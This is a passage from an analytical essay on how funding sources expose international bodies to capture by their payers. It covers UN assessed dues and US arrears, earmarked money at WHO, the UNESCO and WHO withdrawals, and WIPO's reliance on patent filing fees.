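# Independent revenue streams as protection against funder capture in international bodies

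## What funder capture is and how international bodies are paid for

International bodies are organisations that states create for shared tasks, such as setting technical standards, running relief operations or checking whether governments keep their promises. Almost none of them can tax. Most depend on money from their member states, and a state that pays a large part of the bill can threaten to stop when it dislikes what the body does. Some bodies have an independent revenue stream, which is income they earn or collect under a standing rule without asking governments for it each year. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) earns most of its money from patent filing fees, and ICANN, the non-profit corporation that coordinates the internet's domain names, is funded mainly by domain registration fees. The argument for such income is that it lets a body rule against a powerful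 member and still pay its staff. The worry is that whoever pays the fees then acquires the leverage that the member used to have.

### Capture and legitimate control

Funder capture occurs when a body's decisions favour its funders' interests over its mandate. The term "capture" comes from the study of national regulators, where it describes an agency that has come to serve a private interest, often the industry it regulates. Bradley (2011), in *Partner Capture in Public International Organizations*, applied the idea to bodies such as the United Nations. His main case was a billion-dollar pledge to UN causes in 1997 by the American media owner Ted Turner. Turner's foundation chose its own priority areas, and UN agencies competed for its grants. Bradley thought the foundation professional and in many ways exemplary, but he was troubled that a donor could rearrange the priorities of a public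 organisation that answers to states.

Funder capture includes capture by states as well as by private donors. Capture by the users or regulated firms that pay a body's fees is called fee-payer capture.

Funder capture occurs only when an international body departs from its mandate because of a payer's money. Member states are supposed to direct the body. If they vote under its rules to close a programme, and the staff close it, the body is accountable, even if the richest members led the vote and the staff think it a mistake.

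An episode from 2016 comes close to a pure case of funder capture. In April, UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon issued a report listing parties to armed conflict that commit grave violations against children, including the Saudi-led coalition fighting in Yemen. The legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas (2021) recounts in *Funding Global Governance* that Saudi Arabia threatened to cut money for counterterrorism and humanitarian relief unless Ban took the coalition off the list. The American Society of International Law dates the removal to 6 June, pending a joint review, and also records that the Saudi ambassador denied the threat. Three days later, according to the United Nations' *Content of report on conflict-affected children 'will not change,' asserts Ban* (2016), Ban told reporters he had weighed the prospect that countries "would de-fund many UN programmes", and that children in Palestine,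 South Sudan and Syria would suffer as a result. He insisted that the text of the report would stand. The coalition was therefore removed from the list without any change to the evidence, but the list was the formal judgement, and no member state had voted to change it.

Such candour is rare, and Daugirdas points out that Ban was in the last months of his term. Gro Harlem Brundtland, head of the World Health Organization (WHO), was also in the last months of hers when she criticised China in 2003 for its secrecy over the SARS outbreak. Since 2005 the WHO's rules have required its head to report on how well states carry out their duties in disease outbreaks, but the secretariat has presented the data without naming countries. Daugirdas thinks heavy reliance on voluntary contributions may help explain this, but she can't show that it does. Funder capture is generally hard to prove, because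 an official who stays silent to keep a donor leaves much the same record as one who prefers quiet diplomacy.

Funders can also influence an agency without threatening it. Global Observatory's *Beyond Trump* (2026) reports that when far-right governments fund the UN refugee agency UNHCR at all, they are much more likely than other donors to pay for projects that return migrants to their home countries, which is not a primary objective of the agency. Each project may be defensible, and UNHCR is free to refuse the money, but enough of these projects would change what the agency does.

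Reinsberg and Siauwijaya (2023) distinguish types of funding by how donors exercise control. Donors that pool their money have to exercise control together, which dilutes the influence of each, while a donor that restricts its contribution to a theme or country exercises control alone. An international body's constitution provides for control by the members as a group. The risk of capture starts when a single payer holds leverage outside that common procedure, and this leverage can be large even where votes are equal. The Global Governance Forum's *Earmarked Funding at the United Nations* describes political equality in decision-making alongside "extreme inequality in financial leverage".

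### Four kinds of income

The UN System Chief Executives Board (2024), which compiles the accounts of UN organisations, sorts their revenue into assessed contributions, unearmarked voluntary contributions, earmarked voluntary contributions, and revenue from other activities. Devex's *Inside the shrinking income of the United Nations* puts unearmarked contributions at only $5.3 billion in 2024, against $41.4 billion in earmarked money. The "other activities" category is too broad for the study of capture because it combines fees paid for a service with charges owed whether or not a service is used, and the two work differently. This leaves four kinds of income to distinguish: assessed contributions, voluntary contributions, fees for services, and compulsory charges.

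An **assessed contribution** is a payment that a member state owes under an agreed scale, such as its dues to the UN's regular budget. Assessed contributions were once the normal way to pay for an international organisation, but Global Observatory's *Why UN Financing Matters For Effective Multilateralism* (2024) puts them at only 27 per cent of income across the UN system.

An **earmarked contribution** is a voluntary payment that the donor restricts to a stated purpose, such as a government's grant to UNHCR for one migrant-return project. Earmarked money made up 97 per cent of the World Food Programme's income in 2022 and 88 per cent of the UN Development Programme's. Columbia SIPA's *How Funding Sidelined Multilateralism at the United Nations* traces this unplanned reliance on earmarks to the 1960s, when the UN relaxed a ban on them in its voluntary programmes because countries such as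 the Netherlands and Sweden were offering money for particular purposes. About forty years later, earmarked money was the dominant kind of voluntary funding.

A **service fee** is a charge for something the payer asks the body to do. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits, handled satellite filings free of charge from 1963. By the 1990s it had a growing backlog, and its 1998 conference of member states moved to recover the cost from those who filed. Franczak and Abrar (2026) report in *Moving from Crisis Management to Resource Mobilization in the UN80 Process* that cost-recovery services now bring in 21 per cent of the ITU's revenue.

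A **levy** is a compulsory charge on an activity, owed whether or not the payer receives a service. The quantity on which it is charged is the **levy base**. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, which compensate victims of tanker spills, charge the oil industry by the tonne, so their levy base is tonnes of oil.

The last two kinds are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Franczak and Abrar call the ITU's coordination work a natural monopoly, meaning that one provider can do it and a second would defeat the purpose. A satellite operator that wants international recognition for its orbit and frequencies has nowhere else to file. The fee is voluntary only because the operator could choose not to launch satellites, so in practice it works much like a levy.

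### Why dependence gives power

Resource dependence theory is the standard account of how money turns into influence. Pfeffer and Salancik (1978) set it out for organisations of all kinds in *The External Control of Organizations*, building on the sociologist Richard Emerson's earlier idea that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. In Emerson's account, B's dependence rises with how much B wants something A controls, and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere.

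A funder's leverage over an international body grows with its share of the body's income, its freedom to stop paying, and the difficulty of replacing its money. Suppose a government and a company each supply a fifth of a body's budget. The government makes a yearly grant that it can end without giving a reason, while the company must pay to keep a licence it needs to operate. Only the government can credibly threaten to stop paying, and even that threat would be much weaker if the body could recover the lost money by raising everyone else's rate the next year.

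A donor's share of the budget can also understate its leverage. Nienhüser (2008), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, stresses Pfeffer and Salancik's notion of criticality, which is whether an organisation could keep functioning without the resource. A donor that covers three per cent of a budget but pays for the only laboratory has more leverage than the percentage suggests.

Two organizations can depend on each other, and much of the hope for fee income rests on this. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, use the example of General Motors, which needed car bodies from Fisher Body, while Fisher needed General Motors as its main customer. Similarly, an international body that charges fees depends on its payers for money, but payers that need its service also depend on it, unlike donors that give out of goodwill or for influence.

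Pfeffer and Salancik also listed what a dependent organisation can do. It can comply, but Nienhüser explains that this is a poor strategy because others take the success of one demand as a sign that the next will succeed too. On that reasoning, Ban's decision in 2016 did harm beyond that one list, because every government on a future list had seen the threat work. The obvious remedy, as Davis and Cobb put it, is to find and maintain alternative suppliers. A riskier one, which they describe as "trading sovereignty for support", is to invite the source of the pressure onto the governing board, as an international body does when it gives its largest funders seats on its council.

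Researchers who use the theory disagree about how far to trust it. Nienhüser judges it empirically well confirmed, but notes that it does not systematically explain when an organisation gives in and when it resists. Davis and Cobb are more guarded about the original evidence on company mergers and shared directors, because it compared whole industries, and a pattern across industries need not hold for the firms inside them. Wry, Cobb and Aldrich (2013), in *More than a Metaphor*, reviewed every study in 29 leading journals that cited the 1978 book and found that the vast majority cited it only as a formality. Most of this research is about companies. The theory is a good guide to where payers have leverage over international bodies, but a weak guide to how often they use it or get their way.

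The Lowy Institute's *The donor dependency trap in multilateral finance* holds that concentrated dependence on a few governments is a deeper problem than earmarks, which reformers usually attack. For example, according to Daugirdas, Qatar and Saudi Arabia supplied more than 80 per cent of the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism's budget, and commentators connected this with the office's reluctance to address human rights violations in states' counterterrorism work. Lifting every earmark on that money would still have left the office dependent on the same two donors.

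### Five questions to ask of any funding system

"Independent" is too coarse a word for comparing how bodies are funded, because money passes through several parties before it is spent, and each of them can withhold it. The answers to five questions show where this can happen.

- **Who pays?** The number of payers matters as much as their identity. Payer concentration, the degree to which a few payers supply most of the income, is the first thing to look up.
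- **Who sets the rate?** If the payers have to agree to every increase, they can starve a body slowly without ever breaking a rule.
- **Who collects?** A charge that goes straight to the body is harder to interrupt than one that passes through a national treasury, where a government can hold it back.
- **Who approves the spending?** Budget approval is the power to accept or reject a body's spending plan, and it can belong to someone other than the payer. Until 2013 the WHO's member states approved only the part of the budget that their dues paid for. The rest followed donors' wishes, which in the words of Margaret Chan, then head of the WHO, "shapes the agenda beyond the control of Member States". At her proposal they began to approve the whole budget. Formal approval does not guarantee much sight of the terms, however: Miranda Hita (2025), in *Review of donor-led assessments of United Nations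 system organizations*, found that governing bodies across the UN system have limited visibility into the agreements that managers sign with donors.
- **What happens when a payer objects?** The payer may sue, lobby, leave, or simply not pay. Withholding, the refusal or delay of money owed in order to obtain a concession, is the classic weapon, though states also fall behind for duller reasons. Members owed the UN about $1.57 billion at the end of 2025, and Franczak and Abrar explain that its budget rules made matters worse, since the UN had to return unspent credits to members even when the underlying contributions had never arrived.

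A body funded by many small fees can still come under financial pressure, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose that a Dam Safety Office inspects large dams around the world and issues certificates, and that no insurer will cover a dam without one. Four hundred operators each pay the office $100,000 a year, a rate fixed by treaty. No operator supplies more than a quarter of one per cent of the income, and none can leave without losing its insurance cover. Judged only by who pays, the office is about as independent as a body can be. But the treaty also requires a council of twelve states to approve the budget unanimously. When the office fails a dam in one of the twelve, that state blocks the budget, and the office can't spend the fees it collects until its inspectors agree to look again. Now suppose instead that no state misuses its veto, but that three companies buy up most of the dams over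 ten years. The office then has three payers it can't easily risk offending, although the treaty hasn't changed.

The same problem arises for artificial intelligence because some proposals would have an international body inspect or license the most advanced AI systems. Daugirdas identifies setting standards and judging the conduct of member states as work that is especially exposed to funders, and such a body would do both. It would have to rule against some of the richest companies and against the richest states, which would be its largest contributors under any ordinary scale of dues. Franczak and Abrar suggest that the UN could earn licensing income from AI firms that rely on its data and standards. Others propose levies on AI revenue or on compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Most of that money would come from a handful of firms, several of which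 the body would inspect.

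## Member contributions: how the states that pay most gain leverage

International bodies usually charge member states dues according to their capacity to pay, so a few states pay most of the bill. The UN's scale of dues is the best known, and several of its agencies copy it. The General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, sets the scale every three years. The current version, the General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024), runs from 2025 to 2027.

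The calculation starts from each state's gross national income, averaged over three and over six years. It then subtracts an allowance for foreign debt and gives states whose income per head is below the world average a discount of 80 per cent of the shortfall. A state with half the average income per head has a shortfall of 50 per cent, so 40 per cent of its income is not counted. The Assembly then sets a minimum contribution of 0.001 per cent of the budget and a maximum of 22 per cent, or 0.01 per cent for the least developed countries.

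The United States pays the maximum share of the UN's regular budget, 22 per cent. China pays 20 per cent, Japan 6.9, Germany 5.7, the United Kingdom 4.0 and France 3.9, so the two largest payers owe 42 per cent between them. China's share was about 1 per cent in 2000 and rose automatically under the formula as its economy grew. Under the separate scale for peacekeeping, the five permanent members of the Security Council pay more. The US share is 26.15 per cent and China's is 23.78, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2025).

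The largest payer, the United States, has a fair complaint. In testimony to the US House of Representatives, Schaefer (2026) pointed out that it owes more across the two budgets than 184 other countries combined, yet has the same single vote as states that pay less than $40,000 a year. In practice it has more influence than its one vote suggests, because the Assembly adopts most budget decisions by consensus. Any member can hold up a consensus, but the others have more reason to satisfy the one that pays a fifth of the cost.

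### The penalty for not paying

The UN Charter has one penalty for members that fall behind on their contributions. Under Article 19, quoted in the United Nations' *Letter dated 3 September 2025 from the Secretary-General* (2025), a member loses its vote in the General Assembly once its arrears equal or exceed the contributions due for the preceding two full years. The Assembly can still let a state vote if it is unable to pay for reasons beyond its control.

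A state that stops paying altogether loses its vote only after missing two years of dues, and a state that pays a little can go longer. Under a proposed 83 per cent cut to the account that pays US dues, the United States would risk losing its vote only after three years, according to *What Is the U.S. Posture Toward the United Nations?* by the Washington think tank CSIS.

Article 19 also measures a state's debt against its own dues, so a state with a small debt can lose its vote while one with a much larger debt keeps it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in January 2026 Venezuela owed $38 million and had no vote, while the United States owed nearly $2.2 billion and could still vote. Venezuela's debt equalled almost sixteen years of its dues, according to ISHR, a human rights organisation in Geneva.

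UN members backed down when the penalty for not paying threatened great powers. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union and France refused to pay for peacekeeping in the Middle East and the Congo, although the International Court of Justice had advised that these were expenses of the UN. The United States wanted to apply the penalty, which would have taken away their votes in the Assembly. The dispute kept the Assembly from voting on any substantive business. NZPA-Reuter's *Non-Paying U.N. Members Absolved* reports that on 1 September 1965 the Assembly agreed to waive the penalty for the two powers and about a dozen other states.

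The United States is now close to the Article 19 threshold of two years' dues. At the end of September 2026 it owed $1.31 billion to the regular budget and $2.95 billion for peacekeeping, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026). Schaefer puts its 2026 assessments at about $2.2 billion, which makes the threshold roughly $4.4 billion, just above the total debt of $4.26 billion. The debt would have been well above the threshold if the United States had not paid $827 million in September. The former UN official Eugene Chen, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt*, still expected it to lose its vote in the General Assembly in January 2027 unless it paid more. It would keep its vote and veto in the Security Council, Chen had noted in *Is the U.S. at risk of losing its vote at the UN?* (writing as casquebleu, 2025),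 because Article 19 applies only to the Assembly.

### Withholding in the cash crisis

The UN bills its members each January and asks for payment within thirty days, but only a minority comply. By 18 August 2026, 129 of the 193 members, not including China, had paid in full. China completed its 2024 payment on 27 December and its 2025 payment on 29 October, according to Human Rights Watch's *The UN Funding Crisis and Human Rights Work* (2026). Paying this late carries no penalty, and China attached no stated demand, but the UN had to operate for most of each year without money it had budgeted for.

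The United States went further and paid nothing towards the UN's regular budget in 2025, as Yeo (2026) testified at the same House hearing as Schaefer. The UN ended that year with record arrears.

The rule on unspent credits then made the shortfall worse. In a simplified example, the budget was $100 million and one member paid none of the $22 million it owed. The staff froze hiring and spent only the $78 million that came in. Under the old rules, the remaining $22 million counted as unspent, so the UN had to credit it to members against their next dues. The following year, members owed only $78 million in new dues towards another budget of $100 million. If the same member again refused to pay its 22 per cent, the UN received about $61 million.

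On 30 June 2026 the Assembly replaced this rule for a four-year trial. The UN now returns unspent funds only when it has the cash (Global Issues, *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received*, 2026). A state's refusal to pay no longer also reduces the next year's bills, but the UN still lacks the unpaid money.

In October 2025 the UN ordered a 25 per cent cut in peacekeeping personnel, which Yeo puts at more than 13,000 people. In December the Assembly approved a regular budget of $3.45 billion for 2026, with nearly 2,900 fewer posts. That was $270 million, or about 7 per cent, less than in 2025, according to IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*. The 15 per cent cut often cited in accounts of the crisis was the Secretary-General's proposal. In May 2026 the head of UN management, Catherine Pollard, warned members that cash for the regular budget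 would run out in mid-August, the United Nations reported. By October the Secretariat had lost 3,116 regular-budget posts, and Secretary-General António Guterres was proposing to cut the 2027 budget by another 1.2 per cent, according to Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026).

As the UN's cash ran down, the United States put conditions on its payments. Its ambassador, Mike Waltz, promised more payments in February and said "there'll be more reforms with it" (Bloomberg Government, *Waltz Says UN Needs ‘Tough Love’ and Reforms*, 2026). *US wants curbs on China as a condition for paying UN dues* (Brunnstrom, 2026), citing the news agency Devex, reports that the United States circulated two diplomatic notes in April asking for nine reforms. Several were ordinary economies, such as fewer business-class flights, a cheaper pension system and fewer senior posts,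 and another was a 10 per cent reduction in long-standing peacekeeping missions. The notes also asked the UN to stop China from putting tens of millions of dollars a year into a discretionary fund in the Secretary-General's office, a request that has little to do with saving money. Guterres replied that dues were a treaty obligation and "non-negotiable" (Center on International Cooperation, *Death By A Thousand Cuts*).

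The United States then paid $725 million to the regular budget in September, and it is hard to tell what it got in return. Guterres's budget for 2027 would abolish some high-level posts and downgrade 14 others, which resembles one of the nine demands. But he launched his cost-cutting programme, UN80, in March 2025, more than a year before the notes, and a UN without cash would have had to cut posts anyway. A payer that wants a smaller UN can therefore get one by withholding money, even if nobody gives in to its demands.

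In the late 1990s the United States owed the United Nations large arrears and was in danger of losing its vote. Congress passed the Helms-Biden agreement, which released the money in exchange for reforms. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026), one result was a cut in the ceiling on assessments for the regular budget from 25 per cent to 22, which lowered the US share. The maximum in today's scale is therefore partly a result of the United States withholding payment.

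The members agreed to that change and it altered nobody's mandate, so it showed leverage but hardly capture. The recent cuts to human rights work come closer to capture. In December 2025 more than 40 states complained that the savings fell disproportionately on that work. Each had the same voting rights as the United States, and most of the Assembly's members had paid, but the money available still depended on one member. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN80 Solvency Imperative* warns that the leverage gained by not paying has become self-reinforcing, as resource dependence theory would predict.

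### UNESCO and WHO after the United States stopped paying

A state can also stop paying permanently. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, admitted Palestine as a full member in October 2011. US laws from the 1990s forbid payments to any UN agency that does this, so UNESCO immediately lost 22 per cent of its dues. Its members approved a budget of $653 million for 2014–15, with a plan to spend only $507 million. The United States lost its vote in 2013, left at the end of 2018 and rejoined in 2023 owing about $619 million. In July 2025 it announced it would leave again at the end of 2026.

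UNESCO shrank, but Palestine is still a member. Congress made the US return in 2023 possible by allowing a waiver of its own law. Meanwhile, UNESCO had found other funding. By 2025 the US contribution was about 8 per cent of UNESCO's total budget, so the second US departure threatens it much less than the first did.

The US laws may have had more effect on Palestine's choices than on UNESCO's. Palestine did not join another UN specialised agency until 2018, when it joined UNIDO, the agency for industrial development. The United States had left UNIDO in 1996, so it had no dues there to withhold.

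President Trump announced in January 2025 that the United States, WHO's largest funder, would withdraw. It left on 22 January 2026 with about $260 million in dues unpaid. Trump had complained of WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform and the size of the US contribution. In May 2025 the other members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026–27, about a fifth less than the $5.3 billion first proposed. At the same meeting they adopted a pandemic agreement that the United States had stopped negotiating, and raised assessed contributions by 20 per cent, rather than changing policy to win the United States back. By late that year WHO expected to lose nearly a quarter of its workforce by the middle of 2026.

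So both agencies got smaller but kept the policies that the United States disliked. American diplomats had little to bargain over with UNESCO, because the law required a cut-off and didn't let them accept a partial concession. Helms-Biden worked better as pressure because the United States stayed a member and offered to pay its debt on stated conditions. A large payer probably has the most leverage while other members still believe that it might pay.

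Leaving also raises each remaining funder's share of the budget. WHO now depends more on its other large donors, including the Gates Foundation, which has no vote in WHO's assembly.

### How earmarks steer an agency without a vote

WHO was vulnerable to donor influence long before the US withdrawal. In 2020–21, membership dues supplied less than a fifth of its income. Donors tied about 88 per cent of their voluntary contributions to specified work and left only about 4 per cent fully flexible. For years, the Gates Foundation, Rotary International and several governments earmarked so much money for polio that eradicating it became one of WHO's largest programmes. Heart disease, cancer and other noncommunicable diseases, which cause most of the world's deaths, received far less.

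Donors influenced WHO's spending on polio, which is well within its mandate, without having to threaten anyone. The political scientist Erin Graham (2015), in *Money and Multilateralism*, traces this kind of influence to the rules on funding. When contributions are compulsory and unrestricted, a state that wants more spent on polio has to persuade the other members. When the rules permit earmarks, it can instead sign an agreement with the agency's staff, and members who oppose the idea get no vote on it. The governing body still adopts a programme of work, but which parts are carried out depends on these separate agreements.

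Klaus Goetz and Ronny Patz (2017), in *Resourcing International Organizations*, looked at how an agency's staffing changes as its sources of money multiply. The agency needs more people to raise funds and report to donors, and its internal lines of authority change. A programme manager who brings in her own grants depends less on the head of the agency. This matters for capture because the head is best placed to turn down a bad grant.

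Tom Fletcher, the UN's humanitarian chief, said in April 2026 that he could not accept US funds if recipients had to follow an expanded American policy restricting abortion care, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Official Would Reject US Funds with Discriminatory Conditions* (2026). He acknowledged that the money would save millions of lives. Refusing US money would be even harder for UNHCR, which received over half of its government contributions from the United States in 2024, according to Schaefer's figures. In the Center on International Cooperation's *Financing the United Nations* (2026), Thibault Camelli and Patz call for the next Secretary-General to refuse any conditions that stop the UN from carrying out agreed mandates.

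Earmarked contributions give a donor an advantage over assessed ones because it can decline to renew them without owing anything. A state that withholds its assessed contributions breaches a treaty, and the UN publishes the debt.

### Independence without secure income

The broadest comparison of international bodies gives only weak support to the idea that independence comes mainly from money and that agencies with secure incomes are therefore the freest. In *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017), Ranjit Lall studied 53 international organisations. He measured performance using donor governments' evaluations, and he separated the independence an organisation has on paper from the independence its staff have in practice.

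Organisations' independence in practice explained their performance much better than their independence on paper, which explained little. Organisations were more independent in practice if they worked closely with partners outside governments' control, such as NGOs and businesses, or if their work was technically complex. Lall argues that partners will defend an organisation against government interference, and that complex work is hard for any government to supervise closely.

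Lall also compared two food agencies in Rome. The World Food Programme is funded entirely by voluntary contributions, while the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) receives assessed ones. He found the World Food Programme more independent, even though FAO's income is more secure, and attributed much of the difference to the World Food Programme's network of NGO partners.

The sample is small, covering 53 organisations at one point in time, and success may attract partners as well as result from having them. The performance scores also come from governments that fund these bodies and might mark down an agency for resisting them. Money may still matter, and the UN's cash crisis is evidence that it does, but the results suggest that a new source of income would not be enough by itself. Members could still choose the leaders and rewrite the programme of a body that had guaranteed fees but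 no allies.

### The case for dependence

Some people who have studied UN finance want it to stay dependent on governments. In 1993 an advisory group led by Paul Volcker, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, and Shijuro Ogata, a former Japanese central banker, published *Financing an Effective United Nations*. It considered proposals to give the UN income from outside governments and judged them neither practical nor desirable. The group preferred assessed and voluntary contributions because they let member governments keep control of the UN's budget and agenda. (Congress has since taken a harder line, with a law against UN taxes on Americans.)

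This argument is serious because an organisation that is sure of its income can keep a failing programme going for years, and the public cannot vote its managers out. Having to ask governments for money forces staff to explain how they spent the last contributions. Volcker and Ogata also wanted to address late payment. They proposed that members pay in quarterly instalments, with interest on overdue amounts, and that the UN hold larger reserves.

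The argument does not account for the cash crisis, however, in which control passed from the members as a group to one of them. The Assembly voted for a budget of $3.45 billion, but a single state's arrears then determined how much of it the UN could safely spend. In October 2026, India complained that one member owed more than 90 per cent of the regular-budget arrears (The New Indian Express, *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026*, 2026). India had to accept the same cuts as the debtor, although it pays on time and in full.

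A defender of Volcker and Ogata could answer that the fault lies in weak enforcement, and that dues might work as the group intended if late payments incurred interest and a penalty took effect within months. Interest would do little, however, against a state that refuses to pay the original debt. A lower ceiling on each state's share would also help. The Swedish prime minister Olof Palme suggested in 1985 that no state should pay more than 10 per cent of the budget. Under the present scale, that would shift 22 per cent of the budget from the United States and China to other members, which explains why the idea has had little support. All of these reforms also need the agreement of members that benefit from the current system.

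Only the argument's point about control still holds, and members can keep budget approval wherever the money comes from. The International Telecommunication Union already works this way to some extent. In 2024 companies, universities and other non-state members supplied 9.9 per cent of its budget, according to Franczak and Abrar. Another 21 per cent comes from satellite filings and other cost-recovery services. About three-tenths of its income therefore does not depend on governments' dues, but its member states still decide how to spend all of it. Franczak and Abrar find that this helps steady its finances when state contributions fluctuate. They also warn that charging for technical coordination can make an agency look less neutral.

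## Patent filing fees at WIPO

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency in Geneva, relies on service fees far more than the International Telecommunication Union does. WIPO's *Program of Work and Budget for 2026/27* puts income for the two years at 945.0 million Swiss francs, 96 per cent of it from users' fees. Fees for international patent applications bring in 717.7 million, or 76 per cent of the total. Member states' dues come to 35.2 million, less than 4 per cent. If earned income can protect an agency from its members, the effect should be visible at WIPO.

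### What the applicant buys

There is no international patent, so an inventor who wants protection in twenty countries needs twenty patents. The Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT) of 1970 makes them easier to get. James Pooley, an American lawyer who ran the PCT system for WIPO until 2014, explained the process at a congressional hearing (House Committee on Foreign Affairs, *Establishing Accountability at the World Intellectual Property Organization*, 2016). An inventor usually files at home first and then has a year to file one PCT application. Every country in the treaty, 148 at the time, agrees to treat that application as one of its own. The inventor need not pay for separate national applications until thirty months after the first filing. National patent offices still decide whether to grant a patent.

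The fee buys a company convenience and an extra eighteen months to find out whether its invention is worth the expense of national applications. Those applications require local lawyers and often translations.

The basic fee is 1,330 francs. Each page beyond the thirtieth costs another 15 francs, and applicants who file electronically, as almost all do, get a discount of up to 300. A fifty-page application sent as a PDF costs 1,430 francs, which is the basic fee plus 300 for the extra pages, minus a discount of 200.

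An applicant who dislikes the price can skip the PCT and apply directly in each country, whereas a satellite operator that needs the ITU's recognition has no such alternative. However, applicants who file directly have to pay the large bills sooner, so few companies would give up the PCT over a difference of a hundred francs.

### Who sets the fee, who collects it and who covers a loss

Applicants usually pay at their national patent office, which passes the money on to WIPO. A government could in principle order its patent office to withhold the fees. It would then breach the treaty by keeping money that belongs to neither the government nor the office, and it would involve its own inventors in the dispute.

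The PCT Assembly, in which each member state has one vote, sets the fee. Changing it requires three-quarters of the votes cast, although members normally seek consensus. Applicants have no vote, so a company that wants a lower fee has to persuade a government to request it.

Article 57 of the treaty requires that fees normally be "sufficient to cover all the expenses" of administering it. It sets no maximum, so the Assembly may charge applicants more than their applications cost. Member states normally pay nothing towards the system, but they must cover the deficit if a year ends in one. The Assembly sets each state's share, taking into account the number of applications that came from it. A state that does not pay its share within two years loses its vote.

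Article 57 also limits the harm from a blocked budget. If members fail to adopt a new budget in time, the old one continues at the same level. A state that holds up the PCT budget can therefore stop it from growing, but can't stop the staff from spending incoming fees. The imaginary Dam Safety Office, whose council could freeze its income with a single veto, had no such rule.

Another clause requires the PCT's members to bear costs shared by several WIPO treaties, such as buildings and management, "in proportion to the interest" they have in them. WIPO's budget instead divides many of these costs by ability to pay, which is hard to reconcile with the clause's wording. This matters a good deal to patent applicants because the PCT is by far the richest part of WIPO.

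### Where the fees go

WIPO's budget forecasts 560,100 PCT applications in 2026/27. Dividing the expected fee income by that number gives 1,281 francs per application. The true figure is probably higher, because WIPO takes its income estimate from a pessimistic forecast and its number of applications from the central one. In 2024, WIPO received about 273,900 applications and recorded 371.6 million francs in PCT income, or about 1,357 francs per application.

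WIPO estimates that processing one application costs about 565 francs, including a share of overheads such as computing and management. Applicants pay about 2.4 times that amount.

The rest pays for other things, and WIPO's accounts show roughly which. WIPO groups its treaties into "unions", each with its own income and costs. Besides the PCT Union there are fee-funded unions for trademarks (Madrid), industrial designs (Hague) and product names tied to a place (Lisbon). Member states' dues pay for a further group of unions, which includes the main copyright treaty. The figures for 2026/27, in millions of francs, are:

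| Union | Income | Direct costs | Shared costs it carries | Result after accounting adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCT (patents) | 719.7 | 356.6 | 260.0 | +66.6 |
| Madrid (trademarks) | 171.2 | 142.1 | 20.8 | −1.4 |
| Hague (designs) | 17.4 | 37.2 | 0 | −22.0 |
| Lisbon (place names) | 0.6 | 3.7 | 0 | −3.3 |
| Unions funded by dues | 36.2 | 64.7 | 0 | −32.4 |
| All | 945.0 | 604.3 | 280.9 | +7.6 |

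Only unions with reserves above their target and income above their direct costs contribute to shared work. In this budget, only the PCT and Madrid unions do so, and the PCT pays 93 per cent of the total. Of every 100 francs the PCT brings in, about 50 go on its direct costs and 36 on shared work. Another 5 cover accounting adjustments, such as staff health insurance after retirement, and 9 are left as surplus. Most of that surplus offsets the losses of the other unions.

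A cross-subsidy uses one group's payments for work that mainly serves others. If all the shared work counts as cross-subsidy, along with the 59 million francs of losses elsewhere, the total is about 319 million francs, or 44 per cent of PCT income. This is an upper estimate because patent applicants also benefit from shared work, such as when WIPO trains examiners in a country where they want patents.

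Developing countries gain the most. WIPO plans to spend 207.0 million francs on development over the two years, nearly a quarter of its budget and up from 183.4 million in the previous two. This figure includes only work, such as software for patent offices, that WIPO provides to developing and transition countries but not to rich ones. The combined dues of all member states would pay for only about a sixth of this spending. WIPO doesn't state how much of the 207 million comes from PCT fees, but its department for regional and national development will cost 85.5 million, of which the PCT Union will pay 76.6 million.

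### When the United States withheld its dues

In September 2015 the US State Department withheld 15 per cent of its contribution to WIPO over the agency's treatment of whistleblowers. WIPO was the only agency the department penalised in this way, as New reported in *US Congressional Hearing On WIPO Accountability This Week* (2016).

The penalty was 15 per cent of the US contribution to WIPO, or about 171,000 francs at today's rate of about 1.14 million francs a year. France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom owe the same annual contribution. When the penalty was imposed, WIPO was spending some 350 million francs a year. At the 2016 hearing, Representative Brad Sherman said that Congress had "limited leverage" because WIPO was funded by fees, and compared the amount withheld to one congressman's salary. Chris Smith, who chaired the hearing, called the US contribution "de minimis" and asked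 why the government did not withhold all of it. Withholding all of it would have reduced WIPO's budget by about 0.3 per cent.

WIPO is much less exposed to a single government withholding money than the UN, where one member's arrears helped to force thousands of job cuts. Most of the American money WIPO receives comes from companies and inventors. They filed about a fifth of all PCT applications in 2024. Assuming they paid the average fee, WIPO received roughly 73 million francs from them, more than sixty times what their government owed. The US government could cut off that money only by shutting American applicants out of the PCT system.

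The fees protected WIPO when the United States pressed it to stop punishing employees who reported misconduct, a demand that was hard to fault. An agency that doesn't depend on its largest member's money can ignore that member's legitimate demands as well as improper ones, such as favouring its patents or dropping a finding against an ally.

### The investigation of the director general

Most of the complaints concerned Francis Gurry, the Australian who headed WIPO from 2008 to 2020. At the hearing, Pooley and Miranda Brown, Gurry's former strategic adviser, accused him of:

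- sending computers and a firewall to North Korea in 2012 without consulting member states;
- involvement in secretly taking DNA from staff members' belongings;
- steering a computing contract to an Australian company run by a friend;
- retaliating against those who reported him.

Brown added that WIPO staff had told her North Korea had demanded the equipment in return for supporting his election. This was hearsay, and Pooley himself told the hearing that UN lawyers had later found that the Security Council's sanctions did not cover the equipment.

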